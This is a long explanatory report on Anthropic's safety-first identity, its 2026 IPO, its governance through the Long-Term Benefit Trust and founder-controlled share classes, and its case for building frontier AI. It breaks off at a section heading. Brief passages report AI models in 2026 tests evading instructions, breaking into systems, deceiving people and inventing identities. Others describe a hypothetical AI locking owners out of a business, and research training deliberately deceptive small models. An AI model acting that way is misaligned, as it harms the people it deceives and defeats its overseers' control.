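# Anthropic's safety-first identity and its race at the AI frontier

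## What is Anthropic, and what does it claim to stand for?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot and businesses use for work such as writing software. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to put safety first. It now builds some of the most capable AI models in the world, and in November 2026 it sold shares to the public in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. It still describes itself as a "safety-first company", which raises the questions of whether its conduct fits that description and whether governments treat it differently from its rivals as a result.

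### The founding

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, oversaw research at OpenAI and led the project that produced GPT-3, an early large language model (a program that learns to produce text by processing huge amounts of it). He left in December 2020, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research service. His sister Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, also left, as did the other five founders: Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Contrary Research counts 14 researchers, including Daniela, who eventually followed Dario from OpenAI to Anthropic.

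Amodei has explained the departure partly by the people involved and partly by two beliefs the group shared. The first was that a model keeps improving, almost without limit, as its makers put more computing power ("compute") into training it. The second was that computing power does not determine a model's values. "You don't tell the models what their values are" that way, he said in remarks that Contrary Research reprints, so alignment, which means getting a model to hold the aims its makers intend, needs separate work. Someone who held only the second belief could have studied safety on small models at a university, but the two together pointed towards a company that would train large models itself.

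Amodei has also given a harsher explanation for leaving OpenAI, which concerns its leaders. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* summarises a 2025 podcast interview in which he said he left because he had stopped believing they were sincere, not because of a technical disagreement. They made the decisions on governance, safety studies and model releases, and running the GPT-3 project did not give him control over those. He said that anyone who works for a person "whose motivations are not sincere" ends up contributing to something bad. He was milder in June 2026, when Business Today (2026) quoted him asking why anyone would argue with people whose vision they do not share and whom they do not trust. He thought it better for each side to go off and do its own thing.

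This account of the quarrel comes from one man, who runs a company that competes with the other side, so it deserves some caution. If the founders left because the wrong people were in charge, part of their case for Anthropic is that better people are in charge there, and that case depends on how they behave once they have money and power. The founders did not expect to make much money. "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money," Amodei told Kahn (2025), a journalist at Fortune.

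### The mission in writing

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic states its purpose in its certificate of incorporation. A software developer's blog (Willison, 2026) quotes the wording from copies that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the state of Delaware. In 2021 the purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Every later version up to 2024 keeps the opening but ends with "for the long term benefit of humanity". In June 2026 the company's website described its purpose in nearly the same words.

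In both versions, building advanced AI is itself the public benefit, and "responsibly" describes how the company should build it. The charter does not support the view that Anthropic is a safety institute with a product attached. The stated purpose names no danger, sets no limit and gives no test by which an outsider could tell that the company had failed.

Anthropic makes further promises in its list of values, published in *Making AI systems you can rely on*. It tells staff to "hold light and shade", meaning to keep in view both the unprecedented benefits and the unprecedented risks that AI could bring. It also tells them to "ignite a race to the top on safety", in which a leading company with high standards is supposed to push its rivals to match them. And it calls the company's mission "the final arbiter in our decisions".

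Anthropic used the same language for investors in the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator before the share sale. The Los Angeles Times' sceptical commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the prospectus's 318 pages. It also quotes Anthropic's warning that it "cannot assure" anyone that it will achieve that purpose. It then recalls that Google went public with the motto "Don't be evil", and that seven years later the Federal Trade Commission charged it with deceptively breaching consumers' privacy.

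The Google example is a fair warning about mottos, but the parallel is loose because Google was an ordinary corporation, while Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to weigh the company's public purpose. How binding that duty is depends on who can overrule management. The seven founders hold a bare majority of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, but an independent trust has the right to elect most of the board.

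### The size of the company

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had priced them at $83 each the day before and sold 980 million, raising $81.3 billion. A private sale raised another $26 billion. The shares closed the first day at $97.17, up 17 per cent, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes this value as "fully diluted", meaning that it includes unissued shares that employees and others have a right to receive. Counting only outstanding shares, the company was worth about $1.27 trillion.

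Anthropic's revenue rose to $33.2 billion in the nine months to 30 September 2026, from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, Moran reported, citing the updated prospectus. Much of that revenue comes from customers who use Claude for coding. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of that period.

Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into shares rose in value along with the company. The operating loss, which is closer to what the business itself lost, was $693 million.

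Anthropic's future bills matter more for the question of safety. By November, the company had committed to spend nearly $901 billion, mostly on computing power and chips, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026). About $71 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027. Amodei told investors that buying too little computing power would limit both sales and research, while buying too much could overextend the company. Anthropic could still slow down, but many of the contracts can't be cancelled, so it would have to keep paying for capacity it chose not to use.

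### Frontier models and why the founders fear them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write a program, summarise a contract and answer a question in biochemistry. The frontier moves whenever someone trains a better model, so a company that wants to stay there has to keep training new ones, usually at greater cost. In the 2025 interview, Amodei explained the economics with invented numbers. In his example, a company spends $100 million to train a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. The model is profitable, but the company also spends $1 billion on its successor in 2024, so it reports a loss of $800 million for the year.

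Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems increasingly do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Engineers first use a model to write some of the code and run some of the experiments for the next one. The next model is better at that work and does more of it. If this continues, each model speeds up the development of the next, and people do less and less of the work.

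The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) found that Anthropic was already developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to an Associated Press report that ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. People are still in charge, so this is well short of a closed loop, but Anthropic does seem to want one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop" the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

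One way AI could cause a catastrophe is through misuse. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* in 2025 that a model that can help design a vaccine can usually help design a biological weapon too. Similarly, a model that can find weaknesses in software is useful both to people who repair it and to people who break into it.

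The other route is loss of control, which follows from the founders' two original beliefs. If more computing power reliably makes a model more capable but does not reliably give it the right aims, a company can end up with a system that is very good at pursuing something its makers did not intend. A chatbot that only answers questions can do limited damage, but a system that acts on its own for long stretches can do more. Graham's example was an AI that could build a business and then lock the owners out of it. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* quotes the company telling investors that AI could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control". Recursive self-improvement makes both dangers worse because it leaves people less time to find what is wrong with one model before the next arrives.

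There is some evidence for the first steps of this argument. During tests in 2026, AI models got around their instructions, broke into companies' systems, deceived people and invented false identities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). These incidents make it hard to argue that models simply do as they are told. They do not establish that a more capable model would threaten everyone's life, and people who work on the technology disagree widely about whether it would. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that one Anthropic employee put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent. Some people in Silicon Valley think Amodei exaggerates the danger to help his business.

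Amodei rejects the word "doomer". In the 2025 interview he said it was "gobbledegook" to claim that one can prove by logic that nobody will ever make AI safe. He also spoke about his father, who died of a disease in 2006. A few years later, researchers found a treatment that raised the recovery rate from 50 to 95 per cent. On this view, delay also leads to deaths, and Amodei hopes that AI could fit a century of medical progress into a decade.

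Anthropic filled 93 pages of its prospectus with risks. A company that sells shares must disclose its risks, and its lawyers have every reason to be thorough, so the length of these disclosures doesn't prove that Anthropic is sincere. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of extinction seriously, complains that the company mentions that danger only briefly, plays it down, and tries to sound as normal as it can.

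### The tension, from inside and outside

On the day of the listing, Amodei called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He told CNBC that AI now helps to build AI, which is like enabling a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour to go at 200. Anthropic's answer, he said, is to drive at perhaps 90 and put the surplus into "building the model in the right way". He also pledged to take as long as safety requires. The analogy is candid, perhaps more than he intended, because 90 is well below 200 but still 50% faster than 60.

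According to The National, he said in his speech at the exchange that Anthropic talks about the risks "because we think they are avoidable", and that avoiding them depends on the people who build AI.

A critic would say that Anthropic warned that its product might kill everyone, then raised $107 billion to build more of it. Either the company believes the warning and is risking the lives of people who never agreed to it, or it doesn't and is using the warning to sell itself as the careful supplier that such a dangerous technology seems to need. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, about 80 researchers, executives and academics called the company reckless, citing AI's growing ability to build new versions of itself. They included Judea Pearl,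 a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

The founders answer this dilemma by arguing that the risk is real but smaller with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. Whether this is true depends on what the company does and on how rivals and governments respond, so nobody can verify it from Anthropic's intentions, however good.

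### Standing with regulators

Governments have had to rely heavily on AI companies. When CBS News profiled Anthropic in 2025, Congress had not required commercial AI developers to test their products for safety, and the companies largely policed themselves. Under those conditions, officials learn much of what they know about a model from the company that made it, so a company with a reputation for honesty and caution might get better treatment than others.

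Standing, in this sense, is treatment by governments that a company owes to its reputation. Nobody can observe a regulator's trust directly, but four signs of it leave traces in documents and decisions:

- The company gets earlier or deeper access. Officials might show it a draft rule before they publish it, or bring its staff into work that they close to other firms.
- Officials accept the company's word without a check. Suppose Anthropic reports that a model gives no serious help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. An agency that runs its own tests before it agrees is not deferring to Anthropic, however warmly it speaks of the company.
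- Lawmakers or regulators take its wording into their rules, for instance a definition or a procedure that first appeared in one of its policies.
- It gets lighter treatment than its rivals for the same conduct: a smaller penalty, a later deadline, an exemption, or no investigation where others face one.

Each sign is distinctive to Anthropic only if its rivals lack it. If a government institute tests unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the same terms, the whole industry has access and Anthropic's reputation doesn't explain it. Size could also explain access, since officials would probably take calls from any company worth more than a trillion dollars, so the useful comparison is with other large AI developers that emphasize safety less.

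A reputation for caution can also hurt a company. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over the terms for military use of its models. A government that wants fewer restrictions may well treat a company that insists on them worse than its rivals.

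## Who can overrule Anthropic's management?

Anthropic's seven founders can outvote all its other shareholders on ordinary matters, so a serious challenge to management would have to come from the board of directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. The Trust's ability to stop the founders from doing something dangerous may depend on one of the board's seven seats, and published accounts differ on who controls it.

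### What the law asks of directors

The directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders, who elect them and can remove or sue them. That makes it risky for a board to give up a lot of money for the sake of outsiders. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates the problem with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth. In Gadinis's view, turning him down would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a forum for public debate.

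The directors of a public benefit corporation have more discretion, because Delaware law requires them to weigh the public's interests and the company's purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. In a 2023 post introducing the Trust, Anthropic described this as "legal latitude" to consider the wider effects of decisions such as whether to deploy an AI system. A director who votes to hold back a profitable model therefore has a good defense if a shareholder complains about lost sales.

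The same latitude protects a director who votes to release the model. Directors have to balance the three interests, but there is no formula for weighing them. A board that released a risky model could say it had considered the danger and decided that the medical benefits, for example, outweighed it. Anthropic's charter makes this defence easier, because developing advanced AI is part of the company's public purpose.

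Few people could challenge such a decision in court. As Anthropic pointed out in the same post, only stockholders can sue directors over their duties. A member of the public harmed by a model might have a claim against the company for the injury, but not against the directors for striking the wrong balance. A shareholder could in theory sue because the board took too little care, but most shareholders are more likely to complain that it was too cautious.

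Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, according to NDTV Profit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company as saying that its decisions could conflict with shareholders' "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Investors who have read that warning will find it harder to claim later that they didn't expect Anthropic's caution.

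These governance arrangements have little precedent at a company of Anthropic's size. The listed public benefit corporations that La Nación names, Warby Parker (spectacles), Lemonade (insurance) and Veeva Systems (software), are all far smaller. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the newspaper that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

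### From one director in five to a majority of seven

Anthropic's founders did not think the legal form was enough, because it allowed directors to consider the public but left them answerable only to shareholders. They decided to create a shareholder that could vote for directors but had no money at stake. They wrote a first version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the company's earliest investment documents in 2021, and spent the next two years asking lawyers to find weaknesses in it. Anthropic announced the resulting Trust in 2023, calling it an experiment that it was "not yet ready to hold" out as an example to others.

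The Trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) sets out the original timetable, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised they would elect a majority within four years. It also gave its newer investors a board seat.

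The founders chose the delay because they wanted time to correct mistakes in an untried design and thought a young company worked better with fewer people to consult. The delay also left the Trust at its weakest while Anthropic was becoming a major AI developer. In late 2023, when Anthropic had raised about $7 billion, the trustees elected only one of its five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

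The trustees appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to Anthropic's board in May 2025. Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) quotes Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, praising Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society. Hastings said he was joining because he believed in Anthropic's approach. The board has grown to seven seats, with Daniela Amodei as chair and Hastings now the lead independent director.

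### The seventh seat

Accounts of the 2026 prospectus differ on how firm the Trust's majority is. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, writes that the trustees can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders' votes decide the other three. La Nación reports that the Trust controls only three seats outright. In its account, the Trust also nominates a seventh director, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

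La Nación's version is more likely to be right. It quotes Anthropic's statement that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, and "generally" leaves room for an exception. thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, also describes one of the Trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement. If all four are Class T directors and the fourth needs the committee's consent, "four of seven" is the correct number of seats but overstates what the trustees can do alone.

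Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to run a listed company's nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules because a single shareholder, the Trust, elects most of its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Trust's power over the board therefore legally allows a founder to help choose who takes the seat that might break a tie.

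### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees itself, after a year of searching and interviewing. Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, another charity. Jason Matheny led the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. TheWrap linked at least two of the five to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and whose members have long worried about AI.

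Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders' influence was therefore greatest over the first group, which shaped the later ones. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

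The Trust's membership had changed considerably by late 2026, though Shah still chaired it. Its members included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined on 21 October. Anthropic made its prospectus public five days later. Christiano, the alignment researcher among the original five, became a director of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

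The Trust has not always had its full five members. In 2026, spokeydoke, a professor of business ethics, wondered in *spokeydoke's Shortform* whether investors had voted to change its size. The post also suggested that the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but loss of control over AI less well. Similarly, thezvi says the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

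That criticism matters more if the trustees have to judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous than if their main job is to choose directors who will ask hard questions and listen to experts. A former central banker may be very good at choosing such directors. Bernanke also takes the extreme risks seriously. As spokeydoke notes, he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Still, the trustees will sometimes have to decide whether their directors are right to trust management's account of a model, and a group with little technical expertise will find that difficult.

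### Five classes of share

Anthropic's five classes of common stock separate voting rights from the right to a share of the company's value. The table combines the descriptions in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, NDTV Profit and thezvi. "General matters" are the ordinary questions shareholders vote on, including the election of directors outside Class T.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
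|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share; 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes the Class T directors; generally no other votes | None |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon, and the public benefit fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
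| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited special matters only | None |

Founder LLC exists to hold the Class F share. Its members are the seven founders, and each has one vote on how to use the share. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The Class F share keeps its 50.1 per cent however many Class A shares Anthropic issues later, so raising more money cannot dilute the founders' control.

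The founders own much less of the company than they control. Financial Express lists holdings for them totaling about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options and some shares that Dario Amodei votes on behalf of others. At the closing price on the first day of trading, those shares were worth about $165 billion, a little under a tenth of Anthropic's value including unissued shares.

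The founders have committed to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, and Anthropic has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, as La Nación reports. The fund holds non-voting Class N shares, so its stake gives it no say over the company. Five per cent of the first-day valuation would be between $63 billion and $88 billion, depending on whether one counts unissued shares.

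These promises weaken, but don't remove, the suspicion that the founders might risk everyone's lives to enrich themselves. A fifth of $165 billion is still $33 billion, or nearly $5 billion for each founder. Someone who plans to give a fortune away may also want it to be as large as possible, and may feel better about pursuing it. The pledge also gives nobody a vote on which models the company releases.

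### If every public shareholder votes against the founders

Suppose shareholders propose delaying the next Claude model until outside experts approve it, and every Class A shareholder votes in favour. Together they cast 49.9 per cent of the votes. Founder LLC casts its 50.1 per cent against, and the proposal fails.

A shareholder proposal could fail even if three of the seven founders supported it, because the other four would decide how the founders' whole 50.1 per cent of the vote is cast. The three could vote their own Class A shares with all the ordinary shareholders and still lose. If one founder left, the remaining six could split evenly.

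The Los Angeles Times column concludes that public shareholders will have "zero voice" in how the company is run. They can still speak, sell their shares or sue, but the columnist is right about votes on general matters. The Class F share votes as a block and outweighs all other shares, so the Class A votes can't change any result. Protos quotes Anthropic telling investors much the same thing, that they could not swing a vote "regardless of how they vote".

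The defence of this arrangement is that shareholders are more likely to push for speed than for delay. If a large fund demanded that Anthropic drop its safety tests to catch up with a rival, its proposal would fail by the same margin. The structure also makes an unwanted takeover harder, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports from the prospectus. This benefits a company that worries about someone malicious gaining control of its models.

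The founders would still face commercial pressure, because customers can leave and lenders can refuse to lend. But shareholders could not outvote them, so any decision to cut corners would be the founders' own.

### If directors want to stop a release or dismiss Amodei

The trustees cannot fire the chief executive. They choose directors for the board, which in turn chooses him. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the Trust could not remove him or any other employee, even once it had appointed most of the board. NDTV Profit reports that the 2026 prospectus contains the same limit.

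If the three directors whom the Trust elects freely wanted to dismiss Amodei, they would need a fourth vote, assuming all seven directors voted. The three directors elected by the founders' votes would probably oppose them, leaving the decision to the seventh. According to La Nación, the Trust nominated that director and the nominating committee agreed, so both sides probably found that person acceptable. If the seventh director backed Amodei, the motion would fail by four votes to three, and the Trust could not install a replacement for that director without the committee's consent. If Stokel-Walker's simpler count is right, the trustees could replace all four of their directors and try again.

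This assumes that the Trust's directors do what the trustees want, but they don't have to. Directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and they may hear far more from management than from the trustees. La Nación quotes Gadinis as saying, "If they disagree, they will have to go through the effort of removing directors." He adds that the trustees might not be able to remove a majority.

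It is unclear whether the board would get to decide on a release in time to stop it. A board that can dismiss the chief executive can presumably order him to hold a model back, but Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to defer to the board on such questions. The Trust has a right to advance notice of certain major actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. That would give the trustees time to object, but not a veto.

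The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard names the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Narasimhan comes from an industry that has to test its products before selling them, but neither man is an AI researcher. The committee will therefore have to rely on experts, and the most readily available ones work for the management it oversees.

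Anthropic has presented the difficulty of suddenly firing its chief executive as an advantage. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within days after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that when Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen there, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine it happening at Anthropic too.

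Both may have a point. Israel was reassuring people who feared that a few idealists could wreck a company they depended on, and Anthropic's structure does make that less likely. But the same structure also slows down a board that is right. OpenAI's experience also suggests that having the votes isn't always enough to overrule management. Its directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but most of them lost their seats when the staff and investors refused to accept the result.

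OpenAI now has a clearer rule about stopping a release. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes the public criticism that followed the company's late-2024 plan to overhaul a structure in which a nonprofit had undisputed control of the business. OpenAI settled on a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26 per cent stake and can appoint and remove every director, so it needs no consent for a seventh seat. An agreement with California's attorney general also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit power to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On paper, that is stronger than any power the Trust is known to have. But many of the same people sit on the foundation's board and the company's, which Whitehead lists among her concerns in *The IPO wave will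 enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which reduces the problem. However, Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to be willing to overrule him.

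### If founders and employees want to change the Trust

The Trust's designers deliberately left ways to alter it. Anthropic expected the trustees to agree on most changes with either the board or the other stockholders. It also included "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power, on the theory that the company will have less need to experiment and more to lose.

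The founders' 50.1 per cent is a bare majority, so they would need allies, most likely their employees, to reach any supermajority. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees vote through Class E shares, which carry votes only on special matters. The company allocates these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock each person has pledged to charity.

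The number of employees the founders would need is harder to determine because Anthropic's 2023 description gives no percentages for the supermajorities. If the threshold were, hypothetically, two-thirds and the Class F share kept its usual weight, the founders would still need 16.6 per cent of the votes from others. Votes on special matters may well be counted differently, which would change that figure. Stokel-Walker says any change to the structure is very difficult and needs substantial agreement from several parties, so the founders probably could not easily abolish the Trust.

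Employees have some advantages in this role. Many joined because they worry about AI, and they know more about the models than any outside investor. Giving extra weight to those who have pledged money to charity favours people who care about something besides their own wealth. If the founders tried to get rid of the Trust for plainly commercial reasons, some of their staff might refuse to help.

The same employees also work for the founders and own Anthropic stock. At OpenAI in 2023, employees with valuable shares sided with the chief executive against the directors who had removed him. If Anthropic's trustees forced out a popular founder over a danger that most of the staff thought was exaggerated, employees might respond the same way, and they could use their formal votes to do so.

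Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share will lapse, and the Class E shares will expire with it. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. According to The Standard, the board will also divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, a structure companies once used to slow hostile takeovers. Anthropic has planned for the Class T share ending up with someone who doesn't share its mission. Its directors would still have to follow the rules on its public benefit purpose. The public would then be relying on that legal duty, which the founders had thought too weak without a trust to support it.

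### Is the Trust powerless?

People who worry about AI risk were asking this question well before the prospectus. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that Anthropic kept citing the Trust as a safeguard without publishing the agreement behind it. Without that text, outsiders could not tell how easily stockholders could override the trustees. The post accepted that someone might need power over the trustees, in case the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate, and objected mainly to the secrecy.

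One reader of the post distinguished two ways such a body can fail. It may be "ineffective by design", in which case anyone who read the rules would see the problem in advance. Or the rules may look sound but fail in practice, as they did when OpenAI's directors fired Altman but could not keep him out.

The prospectus partly answers the criticism of the Trust's design. The Trust can elect directors, and the large technology companies cannot vote away that power. In 2024, TIME questioned whether Anthropic could withstand pressure from Amazon and Google, which had supplied most of the $7 billion it had raised over the previous year. Both now hold Class N shares, which carry no ordinary votes. But the Trust is now in a weaker position against the management it is supposed to check than against investors, because the founders have also protected themselves. They can outvote everyone else on general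 matters, probably have a say over the Trust's fourth director, and can join with employees to overrule the trustees.

There are few precedents for how Anthropic's mission guardians will behave in practice. In a paper, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter count Anthropic among only three for-profit companies that have ever appointed guardians of a mission with power to override investors, according to Fortune (2026). The others are OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which has accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing the Ben & Jerry's chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism. Neither example is encouraging, but nobody at Ben & Jerry's had to decide whether a product might cause a catastrophe, and two cases are too few to predict what will happen at Anthropic.

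Law professors who have looked at the 2026 structure find it interesting but are not convinced by it. Frazier called it "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but pointed out how much depends on the trustees' character. Gadinis thinks the Trust can hold Anthropic to its mission only up to a point. He puts some hope in the stock market instead, mostly because of the scrutiny it brings rather than shareholders' votes. He told La Nación that a listed company has to disclose more, and that many people will now ask Anthropic questions that it will want to answer to keep investors' trust. The forum's critics wanted that kind of disclosure in 2024, and much of what they can now check about the Trust comes from a document Anthropic had to publish before it could sell its shares.

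## Why does a company that fears advanced AI build it?

Anthropic's founders kept the power to decide how fast the company moves, so a lot depends on why they chose to build a technology they fear. Most of their reasons appear in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a long statement of the company's strategy. Amodei has supplied the rest in essays and interviews. Together they make an argument with four premises:

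1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. Researchers need frontier models to work out how to make AI safe.
3. A careful company with commercial weight can set norms that its rivals adopt.
4. The speed Anthropic adds to the race does less harm than its research and influence do good.

The research and the norms are separate benefits, and the argument could still hold without one of them. But it would fail if AI progress turned out to depend on Anthropic, because the company could then reduce the danger by stopping.

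### Powerful AI is coming anyway

The founders' belief in computing power rests on scaling laws, formulas several of them helped develop in 2019 to predict how much models improve as they get larger. In 2023 Anthropic expected the computing power behind the largest models to grow about 1,000-fold in five years, compared with about 250-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-3. From this it concluded only that broadly human-level AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of arriving within a decade, and it admitted that the whole picture "may be completely wrongheaded".

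Amodei has since become more certain. In a January 2026 essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, he called the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable". *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* includes his estimate that AI may be only one or two years from autonomously building its successor.

A long plateau in AI progress would undermine that forecast. The premise also includes the claim that others would build the technology if Anthropic stopped. Several large companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and some of their leaders don't share Amodei's fears. One company's withdrawal probably wouldn't prevent powerful AI, though it might delay it.

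Critics can point out that the founders, who call powerful AI inevitable, also led the training of GPT-3, which did much to start the race. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei says "some single digit number of people" drove the field forward by seeing what scale could do. If so few people mattered that much, they could presumably have slowed the field too. But he also says the crucial experiments were so simple that anyone could have done them, which suggests that someone else would have done them a little later.

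Anthropic replies that it might prefer a transition spread over centuries, but has to prepare for the outcomes it expects rather than those it hopes for. That is good advice for a bystander, but less convincing from a company that helps bring about the outcome it expects. The pace of AI is also partly a political choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 computer scientists have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, and Amodei now argues for a slowdown. The premise is therefore stronger as a claim that powerful AI will arrive than as a claim about when it will.

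### Safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic gives several reasons for studying safety on large models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is constitutional AI, in which a model judges its own answers against a written list of principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably come only from large models. Anthropic thinks ordinary customer access isn't enough, because researchers need to retrain the models and look inside them.

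The best evidence for this premise would be Anthropic finding a serious flaw in its largest model that nobody could have found in a smaller one. Important safety results from small models would count against it, and Anthropic's own research includes some. Its interpretability work, which reverse-engineers what happens inside a model, grew out of studies of vision models done before the company was founded, and then moved to small language models. Anthropic also planned to train small models to behave deceptively, because doing so with a highly capable model would be dangerous.

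A more serious difficulty is that researchers can study a frontier model without owning it. A government could require AI companies to let in outside researchers, or the companies could volunteer, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it promised to host embedded evaluators (outsiders who assess a company from within, with access to its internal models and data).

Anthropic answers that good research also has to reach products quickly, which takes an institution that both builds large models and puts safety first. Such an institution can also protect work that doesn't make money. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that Anthropic had kept a team on interpretability for about four years while it had no commercial value, and had published all of that work. A guest researcher at another company would have to hope that the company was as patient. Still, none of this requires Anthropic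 to have the best model in the world. *Core views* warns against falling "far behind the frontier", which a company could avoid while staying slightly behind it.

### A careful company can set norms

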